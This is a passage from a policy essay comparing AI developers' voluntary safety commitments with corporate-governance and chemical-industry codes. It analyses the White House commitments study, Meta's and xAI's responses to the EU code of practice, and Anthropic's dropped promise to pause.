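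Even so, the developer designs most of the tests, chooses the evaluators and writes the report. The second complaint in the open letter that Uuk describes is that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for instance on evaluation results and on how much computing power a developer has used. Consob's researchers could test Italian companies' claims by reading published procedures, but testing a frontier developer's claims means rerunning the evaluations with its cooperation.

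### How settled good practice is

It is easy to check whether a chair has exceeded the nine-year limit in the UK Corporate Governance Code. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is harder to apply, because it asks for methods that are "appropriate" or "at least state-of-the-art", and what counts as either changes as research advances. Its glossary defines best practice as what developers of the models it covers accept as best. There are few such developers, so each helps to set the standard by which the AI Office will judge it.

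Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended starting in roughly this way. Regulators would first impose broad principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and add detailed rules over time. They argued that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at prescribing them. They accepted that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. They wanted close oversight from the start because they assumed that developers' incentives differ from the public interest.

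Because practice in frontier AI is still unsettled, a developer has more legitimate reasons to depart from the code than a British board usually has. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, but a listed method could become obsolete long before a review. A developer with a better method should use it, and its explanation could help the drafters improve the next version, as British companies' objections to the rule on chairs and pay committees eventually helped improve the British code.

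But vague standards also make it hard to establish that a developer has departed from the code. Under the chapter, for example, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for "most" risks and methods. A developer that allowed eight days could say that its model was an exception and report that it had followed the code, much as a British company can call its chair's tenth year a "limited time".

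## What does a firm reveal by signing, refusing or breaking a voluntary code?

A listed company has to publish a governance statement even if it dislikes the code, but an AI developer can decline to sign the EU's code altogether. Outsiders therefore first learn whether the developer signed. Its choice is informative only if careful and careless companies tend to choose differently. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a code that American chemical companies wrote for themselves in 1989.

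### Who joined Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent over the 1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

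The codes prescribed practices but set no performance targets. The pollution code called for an ongoing reduction of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in its first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

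In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether such a code can work. They used a federal register in which factories report their toxic emissions to follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill a company must report to the authorities. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

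Companies joined more often if they were larger, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members also polluted more than comparable companies and worked in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox had predicted this, because a company at greater risk of an accident or a lawsuit gains more from being able to show that it followed accepted practice.

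Researchers found no evidence that joining the code made companies improve faster. In the simpler comparisons, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, but few companies did either in those years, so that test had little data. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Someone looking only at members might have credited the code for their progress, but improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members and not among members.

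Members may have looked dirtier than they were. They may have reported their emissions more fully, or needed fewer workers for the same output. King and Lenox measured a plant's size by its number of employees, so a plant with fewer workers would have seemed dirty for its size. If either was true, members had less room to improve than they appeared to have. The study also left out accidents, worker safety and most of the other matters the codes covered. Even so, a customer or neighbour had no grounds for treating membership as a sign of a cleaner company.

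### Codes that expel members

Sanctions may affect which firms join a voluntary code. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade associations' programmes, covering more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, pulp and paper. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting dirtier companies had expelled members for not complying.

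The threat of expulsion could keep companies that ignore a code from joining. Suppose joining costs any company 1 in paperwork and improves its reputation by 3. Every company then gains 2 by joining, whether or not it follows the code. Now suppose the association inspects its members, and a company that ignores the code has a 1 in 4 chance of expulsion, which leaves it 10 worse off. That company now loses 0.5 on average by joining, so it stays out, while a company that follows the code still gains 2.

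Lenox offers the link with expulsion only as a likely explanation. Four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how closely customers in each industry watch their suppliers.

He also describes four company strategies. Leaders join and do the work, while laggards join and don't. Free riders stay out and do nothing, and loners stay out but control their pollution, perhaps because joining would disrupt a system they already have. An outsider who knows only whether a company joined cannot tell a leader from a laggard, or a loner from a free rider.

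Someone with inside knowledge and the power to punish can tell signatories that follow a code from those that don't. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's association, which twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment of a member. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that successful programmes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

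Responsible Care itself moved in this direction. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new, mandatory security programme included third-party verification. The 2000 findings therefore describe the programme in its first years.

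Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories covered by the Clean Air Act that had promised to police themselves. Factories kept these promises more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had promised without being explicitly threatened with punishment. Those with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. Outsiders may therefore learn more from a company's past conduct than from its signature.

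The Commission monitors signatories of the EU's AI code, which should make them more likely to keep their commitments, but some may have signed only to avoid the extra scrutiny that non-signatories can expect.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept to the original wording. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

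OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, and the average was 53.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies without such models passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only 5 reported safety evaluations |
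| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Two had an arrangement to share non-public information with government |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% | Two covered every risk on the White House list |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None did enough to help citizens understand AI |
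| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give two different average scores for how well companies protect model weights, the parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The whole difference comes from the data company Palantir, which scores zero in their text and 100 per cent in one of their tables. They also write that no company got full marks, so they probably intended the average of 17 per cent.

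On most of the commitments, the score measures how well a company documents its conduct in public, but only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish anything. This makes low scores hard to interpret. A company might guard its model weights well without disclosing how, and Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness about security could weaken it. Good documentation may reflect care, but it also takes staff who know what policy researchers look for.

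The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had not defined what "protecting children" required. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed in 76 per cent of cases, whereas two people scoring at random would agree in about half.

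The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten. If membership were unrelated to the scores, this would happen about once in 8,000 times. But the result has several possible causes. Members may be better informed about how to show compliance, since the forum has published technical reports partly to help them meet voluntary commitments. All six were also among the first seven signatories, and the first version of the commitments used several of their models to define its scope.

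Inflection was the only company in the first group of signatories that did not belong to the forum, and it scored 37 per cent. This suggests that signing early was not enough to produce a high score, but one company is too few to separate the effects of membership, size and commitment to safety.

### Sorting the AI cases

The four outcomes used for Tarnside's annual report also help to sort what AI developers have done, although the cases fit less neatly.

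| Outcome | Closest AI case | Why the fit is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | The 21 companies that signed the whole EU code | A signature is a promise, and the AI Office sees most of the evidence |
| Departs and explains | Meta's refusal of the EU code, xAI's partial signature, Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | A developer may refuse the code, or revise its own policy |
| Departs without explaining | The 11 companies with no published safety evaluations in the White House study | Some may have released no model that the commitments covered |
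| Claims compliance while departing | Meta on sharing information, Salesforce on rewards for reporting flaws | Companies and researchers read the commitments differently |

The missing safety evaluations are the strongest evidence of departures in the White House study, because the companies had promised to publish them. Microsoft, which came fourth overall, is one of the eleven companies with missing evaluations. The commitments covered only new models more powerful than those that already existed, so a company that had released none owed no report. Unlike the British listing rule, the commitments did not require companies to give reasons, so an outsider cannot tell a company that had nothing to report from one that had something to hide.

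Some companies claimed more than Wang and colleagues credited. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems. Neither case proves an intent to mislead, because vague commitments allow several honest readings.

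Anthropic publishes a page listing every commitment it has made and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach to other companies, though they add that it does not show whether Anthropic meets their standard. Such a page makes a company's interpretation of its promises easier to dispute.

### Refusing the EU code

In September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories named 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately as having signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list.

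The 21 signatures mean less than their number suggests, because most of the companies are small or specialised and the safety chapter does not affect them in practice. The list also includes no reasons for absences. A missing company may sell no general-purpose model in the EU, may have chosen another way to comply with the law, or may be ignoring it.

On 18 July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice and explained why. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports his two reasons, that the code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contains measures that go far beyond the AI Act. He added that this over-reach would hold back advanced AI in Europe, and that European companies shared this concern. According to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*,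 the EU replied that developers who did not sign might face more scrutiny.

Neither side addressed the other's point. The EU described the consequences of refusing but did not say whether the code exceeds the law. Kaplan, as Kroet reports his reasons, identified no measure that goes too far and no uncertainty that a lawyer could try to resolve. Like the German companies that refused to publish executives' pay, he objected to the code itself, and any developer could have made the same objection. He may still be right, and his second reason has some support because it is disputed whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models, which the code's safety chapter does cover.

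Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is hard to interpret from its record. It had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, and it scored 67 per cent in the White House study, the same as Amazon and higher than IBM and Cohere, all of which signed the EU code. Meta's business model may help explain the refusal, since at that time it let anyone download the parameters of its main models, which makes some safeguards hard to maintain. But Mistral AI also publishes models this way, and it signed.

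The clearest difference between the codes Meta accepted and the EU code it refused is that a regulator backs the EU code. A careful company with cautious lawyers might sign loose promises and reject a detailed text that the Commission could use against it, but so would a company that preferred promises nobody enforces. In Lenox's terms, Meta could be a loner or a free rider, and the evidence to tell which is in its submissions to the AI Office.

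xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, divided the code. Reuters quotes its statement that it supports AI safety and would sign that chapter, but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach". The statement is a little more specific than Meta's, because it names copyright as a problem. It gives no reason for refusing the transparency chapter, whose main tool is a form for documenting a model.

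xAI's choice fits the care reading fairly well, since it accepted the chapter on the gravest risks and refused the other two. But the Act's safety duties do not depend on a signature. If xAI expected to do the work anyway, signing cost it little and earned it some credit. The public could judge between these readings only by seeing the reports that xAI sends to the AI Office.

In the White House study, the seven companies that also signed the EU code averaged 68 per cent, against just over 40 per cent for the nine that made only the White House commitments. This is weak evidence of separation, because the nine include Palantir and Scale AI. Their main business is not building general-purpose models, so the EU code may have little to offer them. Of the sixteen companies, Meta is the only developer of leading models that refused to sign, and a single case is not enough to show what kind of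 company refuses.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote its own voluntary code, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which was the first framework of its kind from an AI developer. It set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed them. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

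Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. By the time a longer laboratory study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that models reaching the thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also argued that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

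Anthropic put other measures in place of the promise:

- It divides its policy into steps it will take regardless of competitors and steps it recommends to the whole industry.
- It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models.
- It will publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though the goals are not binding.

This explanation is better than most that listed companies give, because it states facts that an outsider can check and describes what the company will do instead. But Anthropic's announcement does not contain the word "pause", and it omits the argument that slowing down unilaterally would let less careful rivals take the lead. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that argument was the policy's main justification. Anthropic was more direct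 with the press. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company on "heightened competition".

Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also no longer lists radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations, and gives no reason for these changes. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A reader who praises the policy for explaining one departure well may therefore miss others that it doesn't explain.

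Critics disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did, and that some now put no value on any laboratory's safety commitments. But the 2023 version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. For more than a year before Anthropic dropped it, the written promise to pause had therefore depended on what competitors did.

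Williams and Freund nevertheless hold Anthropic responsible for the misunderstanding, because it gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct it. An outsider who relied on the promise without reading the footnote was in much the same position as an investor who trusts a mistaken claim of full compliance.

They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic could have kept its promise by pausing, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the leading edge, or by using the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They preferred what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and add new reporting. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or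 a pause. A strict promise can therefore encourage false claims of compliance when the company that made it also polices it.

They also object that Anthropic could, without giving up much, have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should push harder for it. The company still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to remove from its reports, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

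Each of the three readings fits some of this evidence. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and revised the policy before reaching the highest thresholds, as a careful company would if it saw that it could not keep a promise. It had also recognised in 2023 that later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. On a less charitable view, it spent more than two years with a reputation for being willing to pause while knowing that it might not be able to meet its own conditions. Competition affects every leading developer, so any of them could cite it, and a company that does so reveals little about itself.

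Readers can at least follow later changes, because Anthropic's policy history page lists three further versions from April and May 2026, each with a marked-up comparison to the previous one. The page has no such comparison for version 3.0, which made the largest changes, though such an extensive rewrite would be hard to mark up usefully.

Anthropic has also made a promise that could test the main reason it gave in February 2026, that competition keeps it from doing more. It will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is similar. If a rival adopted better protection for its model weights and Anthropic soon followed, that would support its explanation. If Anthropic found reasons not to follow, outsiders would have grounds to doubt that explanation. The test depends on a rival moving first, and on Anthropic's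 own judgement of what counts as strong evidence and similar cost.
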